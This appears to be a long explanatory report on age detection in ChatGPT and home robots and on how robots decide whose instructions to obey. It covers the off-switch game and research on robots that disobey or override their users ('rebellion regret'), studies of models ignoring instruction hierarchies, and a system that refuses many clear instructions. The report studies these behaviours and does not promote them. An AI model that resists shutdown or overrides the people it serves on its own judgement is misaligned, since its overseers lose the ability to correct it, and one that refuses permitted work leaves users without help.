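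If the estimated age is under 18, ChatGPT switches on its under-18 mode without asking. Since August 2026 this mode has been ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI is giving to every minor it can detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). ChatGPT also defaults to the safer version when the estimate is uncertain or there is too little information. This matters most for new accounts, which have little history to base an estimate on.

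OpenAI's prediction of a user's age can change. An adult who has used the ordinary version for months may find her account in teen mode after an update, even though she gave her real date of birth at the start. She can keep using it, and OpenAI emails her and prompts her to verify her age. Persona, an outside company, handles the verification and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If she sends an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with her selfie. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting her age.

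The appeal process works least well for the people most likely to need it. A nineteen-year-old who writes about exams and chats late at night may look like a minor to the prediction system. If she also has a young face, her selfie may fail for the reasons NIST found, and she will need a document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in teen mode regard the appeal as an invasion of privacy.

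Correcting the system is even harder when it mistakes a minor for an adult. OpenAI doesn't let parents verify a teen's age, so a parent who knows the system is wrong has to persuade the teen to do it, and the teen may well prefer the adult version. OpenAI warns that if the teen verifies after the switch to the adult version and turns out to be under 18, the parent may have to link their accounts again.

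OpenAI's announcements and help page do not give the rate at which its system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, a figure that both The Decoder and Sherwood News repeat. The Decoder also puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so this error could affect around 12 million of them. The 12 per cent figure comes from a newspaper's account of events inside the company, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. Neither The Decoder nor Sherwood News gives the share of adults mistaken for minors, which is also needed to judge how well the system works.

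Even a perfect check of whether someone is over or under 18 would not provide enough information to apply rules that loosen as a minor's capacities develop.

### Why many of the flagged accounts belong to adults

An invented example shows why both error rates matter. Of 100,000 accounts, 10 per cent belong to minors, and the system flags 90 per cent of the minors and only 5 per cent of the adults. It catches 9,000 minors and misses 1,000, but it also flags 4,500 of the 90,000 adults, so a third of the 13,500 flagged accounts belong to adults.

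The share is so high because there are nine times as many adults as minors to make mistakes about. If *p* is the proportion of accounts that belong to minors, *c* the proportion of minors the system flags and *f* the proportion of adults it flags, then

adults among the flagged accounts = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The same system would be wrong about only 5 per cent of the accounts it flagged as minors' on a service where half the users are minors, but about 73 per cent on a service where 2 per cent are. A company therefore can't assume that the error rate it measured on a homework app will hold for a tax adviser, where minors are likely to be a smaller share of users.

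The system gives each account a score and flags those that reach a threshold set by its maker. A lower threshold flags more minors but also more adults. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows show what might happen with different thresholds.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,700 | 300 | 13,500 | 58% |
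| Middle | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| High | 7,500 | 2,500 | 900 | 11% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 1,500 more minors and flags 3,600 more adults, or about two and a half adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle to the low one flags about thirteen more adults for each extra minor. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for a maker who considers a missed minor between about two and a half and thirteen times as bad as a wrongly flagged adult. That ratio can't be measured, because it depends on comparing different kinds of harm, such as a teen getting sexual role play and an adult having to take a selfie.

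NIST's tests of age estimation from faces show the same trade-off with real data. When Hanaoka and colleagues raised the estimated age needed to pass Regula's algorithm from 22 to 25, the share of minors who wrongly passed fell from 2.1 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of adults who had to prove their age another way rose from 6.9 to 12.6 per cent. Both shares are weighted averages, with the minors weighted towards older teens, who are the most likely to try to pass.

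OpenAI uses the under-18 version when in doubt, which amounts to setting a low threshold. This is easier to defend because an adult can appeal and undo the mistake in a few minutes if she is willing to show her face or a document. If half of the 4,500 adults in the example did so, the other 2,250 would stay in teen mode because they objected to the check or hadn't noticed the mistake.

### One account, several speakers

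All these figures assume that each account has one user. In many homes, a mother uses the family's account for work and her nine-year-old uses it to ask about volcanoes after school. If only one message in twenty comes from him, the system will classify the account as an adult's and give him the adult version. If it detects him and switches to teen mode, the restrictions will apply to her too.

Verification can make this worse. Once a selfie check has correctly established the mother's age, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account, so nothing her son types afterwards will change its category.

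A robot or smart speaker can instead try to identify who is talking each time. This requires recognition, which Hanaoka and colleagues distinguish from age estimation. Estimation produces an age from one picture, which can then be deleted. Recognition compares a new picture with a stored one to check whether they show the same person. The same distinction applies to voices. If a family has registered everyone's voice, a parent can enter their birthdays, so the machine doesn't need to guess ages.

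A robot that identifies people by comparing their voices with stored samples can mistake one person for another. Sisters may sound alike, a cold can change a voice, and a boy's sample will go out of date when his voice breaks. Visitors have no stored sample, so the robot needs a default for them. If it treats unknown speakers as children, it will annoy a visiting grandfather, but if it treats them as adults, it will obey a six-year-old cousin as it would a parent.

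Combining voice, face and height gives a robot limited help in recognising teenagers as children, because puberty changes all three. If each sign were wrong about one teen in ten and the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong about only one in a thousand. Because the errors are related, the true figure would be higher. A tall fourteen-year-old with a deep voice and the beginnings of a moustache will look like an adult by every measure the robot has. A parent's record of his birthday would be better evidence than another sensor.

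### The price in privacy

Measuring height intrudes on privacy less than the other methods that involve measuring a person. A simple depth sensor can do it without recording a face, and the robot can delete the measurement as soon as the person has walked past. Asking for an age also reveals little, particularly if the service asks only whether the user is over 18. A linked account reveals who a child's parents are and gives them some control over her settings, though OpenAI says that it doesn't let them read her conversations.

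Estimating age from a face can also be fairly private, since the software doesn't need to keep the picture or anything derived from it. In practice, privacy depends on the company, and a camera in the hall will capture everyone who visits. A microphone used to detect children has to process adults' speech as well. If the device recognises individual people, it must also store a sample of each person's face or voice, and people can't change these as they would a password if the sample is stolen.

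Identity documents are the most accurate way to check a user's age, but they also reveal the most about the user. Persona, which verifies ages for OpenAI, deletes an uploaded document or selfie within seven days of verification, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This limits the potential damage from a leak, but the user must still trust a company she may never have heard of.

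Predicting age from behaviour requires no action from the user, so it is convenient but easy to overlook. In the worked example, the system has to analyse the behaviour of 90,000 adults to catch 9,000 minors. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so even the general topic of a conversation can be sensitive. OpenAI lets some users verify their age instead, but they have to give Persona a selfie or a document.

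There is a serious argument for collecting more data, because better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. If an extra signal let the system in the example catch 95 per cent of minors while flagging only 2 per cent of adults, it would miss 500 minors instead of 1,000 and wrongly flag 1,800 adults instead of 4,500. Fewer adults would then have to send a picture of their passport. According to J, collecting less data may reduce accuracy and leave younger teens unprotected. OpenAI said in 2025 that it puts teens' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflict.

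However, the extra data would come from everyone, including the minors the system is meant to protect. A 15-year-old girl who knows that the assistant is checking her conversations for signs of her age may stop asking it about things she can't ask about at home. A company that collected the data for safety may also find other uses for it. And the extra data helps less near the age boundary, because no amount of information about bedtimes and homework will reliably distinguish a girl a month short of 18 from one a month past it.

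J thinks companies give up too easily when they treat safety and privacy as a direct trade-off. A phone can estimate age from a face without sending the picture anywhere. An organisation that has already checked somebody's passport can use a cryptographic proof to give her a digital token that confirms she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. These methods would prevent much of the loss of privacy for adults with a recent phone and a passport. They do less for people with neither, and somebody still has to see the passport once.

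A designer can also have the robot seek only as much certainty about who is asking as the request requires. A robot doesn't need to know a person's age to play a song or to stop hugging her. It could use height to decide whether to bring the round-ended scissors, since an adult who gets the wrong pair will ask again. It has good reason to find out exactly who is asking before it unlocks the front door at midnight.

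## How a robot decides whether to carry out an instruction

Once a robot has recognized that a four-year-old is speaking, it still has to decide whether to do what she says. Some engineers give the robot a list of conditions that an instruction must meet. Others have it estimate how much good or harm obeying would do.

### Five conditions

Linguists use the term *felicity conditions* for the conditions that must hold for an instruction to be appropriate, such as the speaker's standing to give it. An order to march is a proper order from a sergeant but not from a passer-by. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built five such conditions into a program for the small humanoid robot Nao:

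- Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
- Priority and timing: it is free to do it now.
- Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
- Permissibility: doing it would break no moral or social rule.

The program doesn't simply go down this list. It first works out from the wording whether the speaker wants the robot to do something, and then looks for a stored script for the task. If there is no script, the robot replies that it doesn't know how. If there is one, the program checks social role and permissibility together, using the rule

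obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*).

The robot adopts the speaker's request as a goal if it has an obligation to carry it out and no permission to leave it undone. It starts the task only after adopting the goal. If the script for the task fails, the robot looks up the reason, such as a broken arm or a more urgent job, and reports it.

Whether the robot is obliged to follow an instruction depends on the speaker's role. A supervisor can set the robot ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set goals on a reserved list. The robot has no obligation to someone with neither role, so it refuses the order. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated such a refusal. In their example, a single principle determines whether an action is permissible. The robot may decline to do anything that could possibly harm anyone, including itself.

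In the main demonstration, Nao stands on a table, where it sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. The person then orders it to walk forward, towards the edge. The robot accepts at first because it has no information against doing so, but the walking script switches on its sonar, which detects no surface in front. The script fails, and the robot explains that "there is no support ahead". The robot now believes the surface is missing, so when the person repeats the order, it rejects the order at an earlier stage, as impermissible, and answers that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot's rule about edges allows exceptions, and it treats the promise as one. When the person gives the order again, the robot walks off the table, and the person catches it.

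The robot can't judge whether a promise to catch it is reliable. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call it "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. A four-year-old could have caused the same fall without malice, by sincerely promising to catch the robot and then failing because it weighs more than four kilograms.

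### The ball and the window

In an article for The Conversation, Scheutz gives the example of a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. The ball might land harmlessly in the yard, or in a busy street, where it could make a driver swerve and crash. The five conditions apply to her order as follows.

| Condition | What the robot has to find out | Does it matter who is speaking? |
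|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it has a script for throwing | No |
| Capacity | Whether its arm works, the ball is within reach and the window is open | No |
| Priority and timing | Whether it is busy, for instance helping a boy into his coat | Sometimes, since a teacher may interrupt a job that a child may not |
| Social role | Whether this girl may set it this goal | Yes |
| Permissibility | Whether the ball could hurt somebody | Yes, if the robot relies on what she tells it |

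Under the role condition, the designer has to decide what role to give the girl. Without one, she couldn't get the robot to throw her the ball in a game of catch, but as a supervisor she could give it every ordinary order that a teacher can. The designer could add a lower role with its own short list of permitted orders, like the list reserved for administrators. A child could then have the robot throw a ball to someone, fetch a toy or read a story. Throwing things out of windows wouldn't be on her list, so the robot could refuse without working out where the ball would land.

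*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues) describes three mistakes a robot might make about roles. It might follow a stranger who asks it to come along. A care-home robot might leave the common area, where it should be available, because a resident wants help in her room. A robot helping a contractor might respond to his request for another plank by tearing one off the neighbour's fence. The contractor has the standing to ask for a plank, but not for one from the neighbour's fence. Similarly, a child may be entitled to ask for a ball, but not for the one another child is holding.

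If the girl passes the role check, the permissibility rule will block her instruction, but it would also block nearly every other instruction, as a broad reading of Asimov's First Law would. Scheutz describes the rule as allowing the robot to refuse, but in the 2015 program the permission works as a ban, because the robot adopts a goal only if it isn't permitted to leave that goal undone. The program also cannot record that one harm is far more likely, or far worse, than another.

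Permissibility can also depend on the speaker. The robot on the table accepted a promise as an exception, so the girl might tell the daycare robot that her father is in the yard and will catch the ball. The robot should look out of the window or ask a teacher before it believes her. Scheutz also imagines a child who pretends to play catch in front of the open window and then ducks. Her instruction to throw her the ball appears to meet all five conditions. The robot would have to work out what she intended, and he says his lab's programs are still a long way from handling such cases.

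### The off-switch game

Decision theory can take account of how likely and how serious a harm is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only objective is to benefit one person. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

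Let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is what the robot can expect if it leaves the decision to the person, and the second is the best it can expect by deciding alone. The robot should defer when Δ is positive.

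Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first consider a person who allows every good action and blocks every bad one. They prove that deferring to her is never worse than deciding alone, and that it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot learns from her decision, because she switches it off only if the action would be bad for her.

People make mistakes, so the second part of the analysis uses a "noisily rational" person, for whom

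*π*(*U*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)).

The number *β* measures how unreliable the person is. At 0 she never errs, and as *β* grows her choices become more random. The table applies the formula to an invented action that is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. Without her input, the robot would expect −0.5 from acting, so it would do nothing, which is worth 0. Deferring to her is better only if its expected value is above 0.

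| Unreliability (*β*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of deferring | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The value falls steadily, and once *β* is a little above 5 the robot does better to ignore the person. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage splits into a gain and a loss:

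Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(correction).

A robot gains a lot from letting a person decide when it is unsure and her approval rises quickly as the action gets better for her. It loses a lot when it has good reason to favour one choice and she often overrules that choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates that a robot has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off when it is too certain of what she wants.

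The formula for human error doesn't suit small children, because it assumes that people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. Under this formula, someone who allows 80 per cent of actions worth +1 would allow only about one in 250 of those worth −4. But a four-year-old may judge well when the robot should fetch biscuits and still be wrong about hot pans half the time. It is more realistic to model the child with separate error rates for helpful and harmful actions.

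### What an order is worth

Suppose the action is letting the dog into the playroom. With probability 0.7 this cheers everyone up, which is worth +1, and with probability 0.3 the dog knocks the baby over, which is worth −4. An adult gives the order in 95 per cent of the cases where it would help and 5 per cent of those where it would do harm. A child, who loves the dog, gives it in 80 per cent and 50 per cent. A robot that lets the dog in whenever it gets the order, and otherwise does nothing, can expect

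adult: 0.7 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.605

child: 0.7 × 0.80 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.50 × 4 = −0.04.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot should obey the adult and not the child. After the child's order, the chance that the dog will do good is about 79 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent it must exceed for the robot to obey, because the harm is four times as large as the benefit. If she gave the order in 45 per cent of the harmful cases instead of 50, obeying her would be worth 0.02.

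Now suppose the baby is out and the worst the dog can do is knock down a tower of bricks, which is worth −1. Obeying the same child, with the same error rates, is now worth 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41. A robot that considered only the speaker's age would get one of the two cases wrong, so it also needs to consider the stakes.

Very little of the 0.41 comes from the child's judgement, though. With only bricks at risk, the robot can do as she asks because it would expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 from letting the dog in even without an order. Her order adds 0.01 to that, and an adult's would add 0.25.

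With these error rates, the robot should obey the child until the harm is about 3.7 times the benefit, and the adult until it is about 44 times. The figure for the adult depends heavily on how careful he is. If he gave the order in 20 per cent of the harmful cases instead of 5, the figure would drop to about 11.

Nobody has measured such rates for a particular girl and a particular dog, so a robot could only guess at precise values. But a designer doesn't need much precision to sort instructions by the worst outcome they could lead to. The robot can obey almost anyone if the worst outcome is a mess on the floor, but if a baby could be injured, it needs to hear from a reliable person or check the room itself.

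### When the robot has the wrong model

In the off-switch game the person makes a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them. Each possible action has a set of features, such as how warm or how noisy it is, and its value is a weighted sum of these. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from the orders so far. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the person has just ordered a different one.

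Milli and colleagues use the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra value a robot gains by sometimes departing from a person's orders instead of always following them. They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot's model is correct and it makes the best possible use of the evidence. Blind obedience does equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from her orders, but the gain takes longer to reach because unreliable orders are poor evidence of what she wants. A robot therefore has the most to gain by sometimes disobeying a small child, but it also needs the most time to learn when to do so.

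All this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues added irrelevant features to some robots' models and left features out of others. The robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Milli and colleagues call this negative autonomy advantage "rebellion regret".

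Suppose a five-year-old tells a robot not to wash her filthy blanket. The robot's model of what she wants includes cleanliness and warmth but not smell, and it assumes five-year-olds are unreliable, so it washes the blanket. She then can't sleep because the familiar smell is gone. Her order was evidence that the model was missing something, but a robot that expects bad orders from children will attribute the order to her age.

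Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period as a safeguard. During the trial, which lasts ten orders in their simulation, the robot obeys every order and checks what it would have done on its own. With the estimation method they prefer, a robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a person's first order. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In the simulation, this helped the robots with missing features and left the others no worse off in the end. With a four-year-old, the trial would have to be limited to harmless orders, since a robot that obeyed a child's every order in a kitchen could do a lot of damage within ten minutes.

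Another advantage of the preferred method is that the robot makes the same choices however unreliable it assumes the person to be. But the proof assumes that the level of unreliability is the same for all orders, so it doesn't cover a family robot that takes orders from a mother and her six-year-old without knowing which of them is speaking.

For now, the paper recommends making robots that "err on the side of obedience". That is sensible for an adult owner, whose odd orders usually have a reason. For a child, it is sensible when the instruction is about blankets, but not when it is about the baby and the dog.

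### Why "stop" is different

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off has a value of 0, which is about right in most homes. An order to act can cause harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, while an order to stop usually leaves nothing worse than an unfinished job, and anyone can tell the robot to carry on. A robot can therefore accept "stop" from people whose other orders it should question.

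Suppose a father has told the robot to vacuum the playroom. The job is worth +1 if the hamster is in its cage, which has probability 0.9, and −4 if the hamster is loose, which has probability 0.1. If the robot ignores the child, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If it lets her stop it, and she is as unreliable as she was about the dog, she will let through 80 per cent of the good jobs and 50 per cent of the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. The robot does slightly better by listening to her, even though she wrongly stops one good job in five, because she sometimes knows that the hamster is loose.

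A robot should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show her "a big red off switch", because the car's task is clear and she could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving, let alone respond properly. They add that this argument depends on her limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Milli and colleagues say that a car shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident, but should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow.

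The toddler also shouldn't have the switch because stopping dead in the fast lane is more dangerous than driving on, so stopping isn't worth 0. But the car shouldn't ignore her, because she may have caught her fingers in the belt or be about to be sick. The car could slow down, pull over at the next safe place and call a parent.

Stopping immediately could be dangerous when a robot is carrying hot oil or holding a four-year-old back from the kerb. A designer could define "stop" as moving to the nearest safe state, whoever gives the order. A robot hugging the child on the sofa would then let go at once, while a robot holding her at the kerb would step back from the road before letting go.

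### What the calculations leave out

Both models treat an order only as evidence of what would be good for the person, so neither includes the speaker's authority to give it. The Scientific American article describes a robot that accompanies an elderly woman to a park. She dozes off on a bench, a prankster orders the robot to buy him a pizza, and it leaves her there alone. Even if somebody else were watching her, the prankster would have no right to send her robot for pizza. The social-role condition accounts for this, but the models' calculations don't. The calculations also miss the opposite case, in which a child is entitled to choose the colour of her own bedroom even though she will soon tire of it.

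The off-switch game also leaves out learning, because it lasts only one round. If a seven-year-old has the robot put salt in the pancakes instead of sugar, the model counts only the loss, although she will probably read the label next time. Learning can change the decision about the dog. If a few harmless mistakes lowered from 50 to 40 per cent the share of harmful cases in which the child gives the order, the value of obeying her would rise from −0.04 to 0.08.

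Fairness is a harder problem. A robot that has just met a six-year-old would have to estimate her error rates from those of six-year-olds in general, so a careful child's instructions would count for less because other children are careless. The same reasoning would justify giving less weight to any group's instructions if they turn out worse on average. People with strong accents might be one such group, if the robot often misheard them and counted its own mistakes as theirs.

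Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note the limitation that the person with the switch is the robot's only source of information. In a real playroom, the robot could look for the baby or ask the child's father.

### Asking before acting

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) lets a robot that runs on a language model ask about an instruction, as well as carry it out or refuse it. The system queries the model repeatedly about the instruction and turns the answers into probabilities that it is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. A table of penalties then determines what the robot does. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking about a clear instruction has a penalty of 1. This rises to 2 if the instruction is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out.

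If an instruction is either clear, with probability *p*, or unsafe, the expected loss is 20(1 − *p*) from carrying it out and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from asking. The robot therefore acts only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95 per cent. It refuses if *p* is below 40 per cent and asks in between.

The system classes an instruction as unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or if the speaker isn't authorised to give it. It would therefore treat a child's unauthorised request for a biscuit the same as a request for the bread knife. The robot's operator can change the costs, and if the cost were 5 instead of 20, the robot would act at 75 per cent. A home robot would need separate costs for dangerous instructions and those that are merely not allowed.

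Derner fitted the system on household instructions, then tested it on new household instructions and on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. He used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. None of them carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. But they carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92 per cent when Derner simply asked the same models what to do.

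The test also included a second round in which the robot asked the person to clarify an unsafe instruction, and she replied that she meant exactly what she said and it should go ahead. The system still carried out none of the unsafe instructions. Determined six-year-olds argue in much the same way, and this kind of reply, unlike a promise to catch the robot, adds no new information. The scenes and instructions were all in writing, so no robot had to recognise a voice or notice a hazard for itself. The robot also directed its question to whoever had given the instruction, and a six-year-old is often the wrong person to ask.

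### Language models that rank their instructions

Many assistants now run on language models, which developers train to prioritize instructions according to their source, using a ranking called an instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. The platform's rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the settings for the individual user, the user's messages and, last, whatever the model reads from tools and data. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

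These levels rank instructions by the type of message they arrive in, regardless of who gives them. A mother and her son both speak to the assistant through user messages, so their instructions count equally. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this equal ranking within a message type as a basic flaw. The mother's rules could go into the user settings, where they would outrank anything her son typed, but on a shared account they would also outrank anything she typed.

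Models don't reliably follow even the rankings they have. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that separating the developer's instructions from the user's didn't make models reliably prioritise one over the other, even in simple conflicts about formatting. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, and varied only how the instructions reached the model. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either one followed the first. The study also numbered some instructions by priority and told the models that the lower number wins, but no model reliably kept to even two ranks. When two instructions conflicted, at most 3 per cent of replies mentioned it. If a smart speaker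 passed on everything said in a kitchen as a single message, the model could follow whoever spoke first, and would probably not mention the conflict.

When models are told who is speaking, stronger ones are better at handling requests from several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on competing requests from people with different levels of authority, such as a chief executive and an engineer. On a 100-point score for choosing the right requests to accept, Gemini 3 Pro reached 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 96.9. Models carried out the accepted requests less accurately when those requests conflicted than when they were compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent. The tests used invented offices rather than families,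 and the models were given each speaker's identity with the request.

Telling a model the speaker's age may change little unless the designer also states how the model should treat a speaker of that age. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that describing a partner's credentials and expertise had almost no effect on how far a model deferred to that partner. Telling the model outright that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgement significant weight worked much better. That experiment wasn't about children, but the household test by Kim and colleagues is consistent with its result, since the models there were following explicit house rules about age.

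Yang and colleagues write that the fixed ranking of people in their test is "not a recommendation". They think an assistant should determine who has authority from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest its decisions. They also found that many models leaked more private information as a conversation went on, and argue for checking authorisation outside the model. In a home robot, an ordinary program could hold the list of who may unlock the front door and when, while the language model interprets the seven-year-old's request and decides how to answer her. However well she argued, the door would stay locked unless the list allowed her to open it or someone with the authority to change the list did so. Briggs and Scheutz's robot already has one component for roles and rules and another for conversation.

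## Conflicting instructions from parents and children in one home

Someone has to list who may unlock the front door, and the people in a home may disagree about who should be on the list. Suppose a family shares one home robot. The mother bought it and set up the account, and the father uses it every day but has never opened the settings. Their sixteen-year-old daughter wants it to stay out of her room, and their ten-year-old son wants it to play music. A babysitter is in charge on Saturdays, and the son's friend, who sometimes stays the night, has found that the robot answers him too.

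Few makers have designed their products for homes where parents and children give conflicting instructions. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) wrote that smart-home technology often worked badly when several people shared it and sometimes lacked even basic access control, the settings that determine who may do what.

### What adults would let a child control

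He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, asked 425 American adults what different people should be allowed to do with the connected devices in a home. They used a pilot survey to choose 22 functions, such as switching on lights, playing music, ordering goods online and seeing whether a door is locked. They also chose six people to represent a range of trust levels: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Each participant considered one function and decided whether each of the six people should be allowed to use it always, sometimes or never.

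Averaged over the functions, 93.5 per cent of participants would always give a spouse access. Only 8.3 per cent would always give it to an 8-year-old child, and 69.4 per cent never would. The neighbour was the only person with less access than the child.

The answers also varied between functions of the same device. Participants were much more willing to let people play music through a voice assistant than order goods through it. For ordering, 94.7 per cent would never give the 8-year-old access, while 73.7 per cent would sometimes give it to the 16-year-old. Only about 19 people judged each function, so 94.7 per cent is 18 of 19 people. A gap this wide is probably real, but one person's answer could account for a five-point difference between two functions.

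Participants gave a 16-year-old more access than an 8-year-old for 12 of the 17 functions they judged for both. Many feared that a young child would ruin the settings or get into danger. One would never let an 8-year-old see which doors were locked, because a child that age shouldn't leave the house alone, although seeing whether a door is locked doesn't let the child open it.

On average, 78.1 per cent of participants said that a user's age should affect access, more than for any other circumstance in the survey. But their reasons were mostly about competence, and one participant cared only about how capable the person was with technology, regardless of age. About half would also consider how someone had used the device recently, and one would give a child more access after a period of responsible use. This is a practical way for children to earn authority as they become more capable.

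The survey included no children or teens, which is its biggest gap. Its questions were also hypothetical, since many participants didn't own such devices or live with the people they were asked to imagine.

### What children and teens want

Studies of smart homes have often relied on parents to describe the risks to their children. *Child Safety in the Smart Home* (2022), for example, reports interviews with 23 parents. More recent studies also include children. *FamiData Hub* (2025) describes sessions in which 30 children and 25 parents discussed and sketched future uses of household data. The researchers found that families risked losing control over their own norms and having less say in decisions that rely on the data.

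*Families are messy* (CHI 2026 map, 2026) summarises a study by Kaiwen Sun and colleagues of nine families with children aged 6 to 11, in which the children led tours of their homes. The researchers found recurring tensions between parents and children, including over monitoring that parents regard as care. The children also actively negotiated the rules. Sun and colleagues therefore want devices to help families reach compromises instead of just enforcing fixed rules. The families were mostly affluent and well educated, and nobody has yet tested such a device in a home.

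*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a 12-person workshop in which children emphasised fair turn-taking as the way for an assistant to settle conflicts. This would work well when a brother and sister both want to choose the next song. It wouldn't help when a mother sets a bedtime, because she isn't sharing that decision with her child.

Teens and parents disagree most clearly about monitoring. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) reports that, in earlier research, parents tended to see value in monitoring and teens were generally averse to it. They also differ over the photographs and written records that smart locks and cameras keep, according to research cited in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026).

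### Four rules and one bedtime

Suppose the mother has set a rule that after half past eight, the lights in her son's bedroom stay off and the robot plays no music there. At nine on Saturday, with both parents out, he asks for the lights and music. The babysitter, standing in the doorway, says that's fine.

If the owner's instructions take priority, the robot refuses. Many homes probably end up with this rule without choosing it because, as *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* points out, whoever picks and installs a device often keeps control of its settings. But buying a robot is a poor reason for one parent to have more authority over a child than the other. If the father rang to say that his son could stay up, the robot would have to ignore him. The limit may also outlast the reason for it, for example if the mother set it for school nights and it is now July. *You Can't Just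 Automate It* (2026) warns that once someone programs a schedule into a smart home, a personal preference can start to look like a household decision and last as long as one.

A fixed ranking could put both parents at the top, followed by the babysitter, the daughter, the son and visitors. The father can now lift the limit, but the robot still refuses the babysitter because the mother outranks her. Under a strict ranking like the one Yang and colleagues used, it doesn't matter how little the mother would mind or how badly her son needs the light. Even if he has just been sick on the carpet, the babysitter will have to use the wall switch. The ranking also covers every subject, so the daughter could turn off her brother's music simply because she is older.

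Weijia He and colleagues recommend setting permissions for each function, so the boy's requests for light and music would be handled separately. Under the defaults they drew from their survey, anyone at home may adjust the lights, so the lights would come on. Babysitters may adjust only the lights and the temperature, so the babysitter's agreement wouldn't get him any music. The defaults aren't fully consistent, since another bars children of primary-school age from using any function without supervision, which would stop a boy on his own from turning on the lights.

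The mother's limit would be an exception to these defaults. In the format that He and colleagues propose, each permission combines a function, a type of person and the circumstances, so she could allow music after half past eight whenever a babysitter agrees. But the survey's 22 functions and six types of people make 132 pairs, and if each of its eight circumstances had just two settings, a complete list would have 33,792 entries. No parent will fill that in, so most families would keep the maker's defaults.

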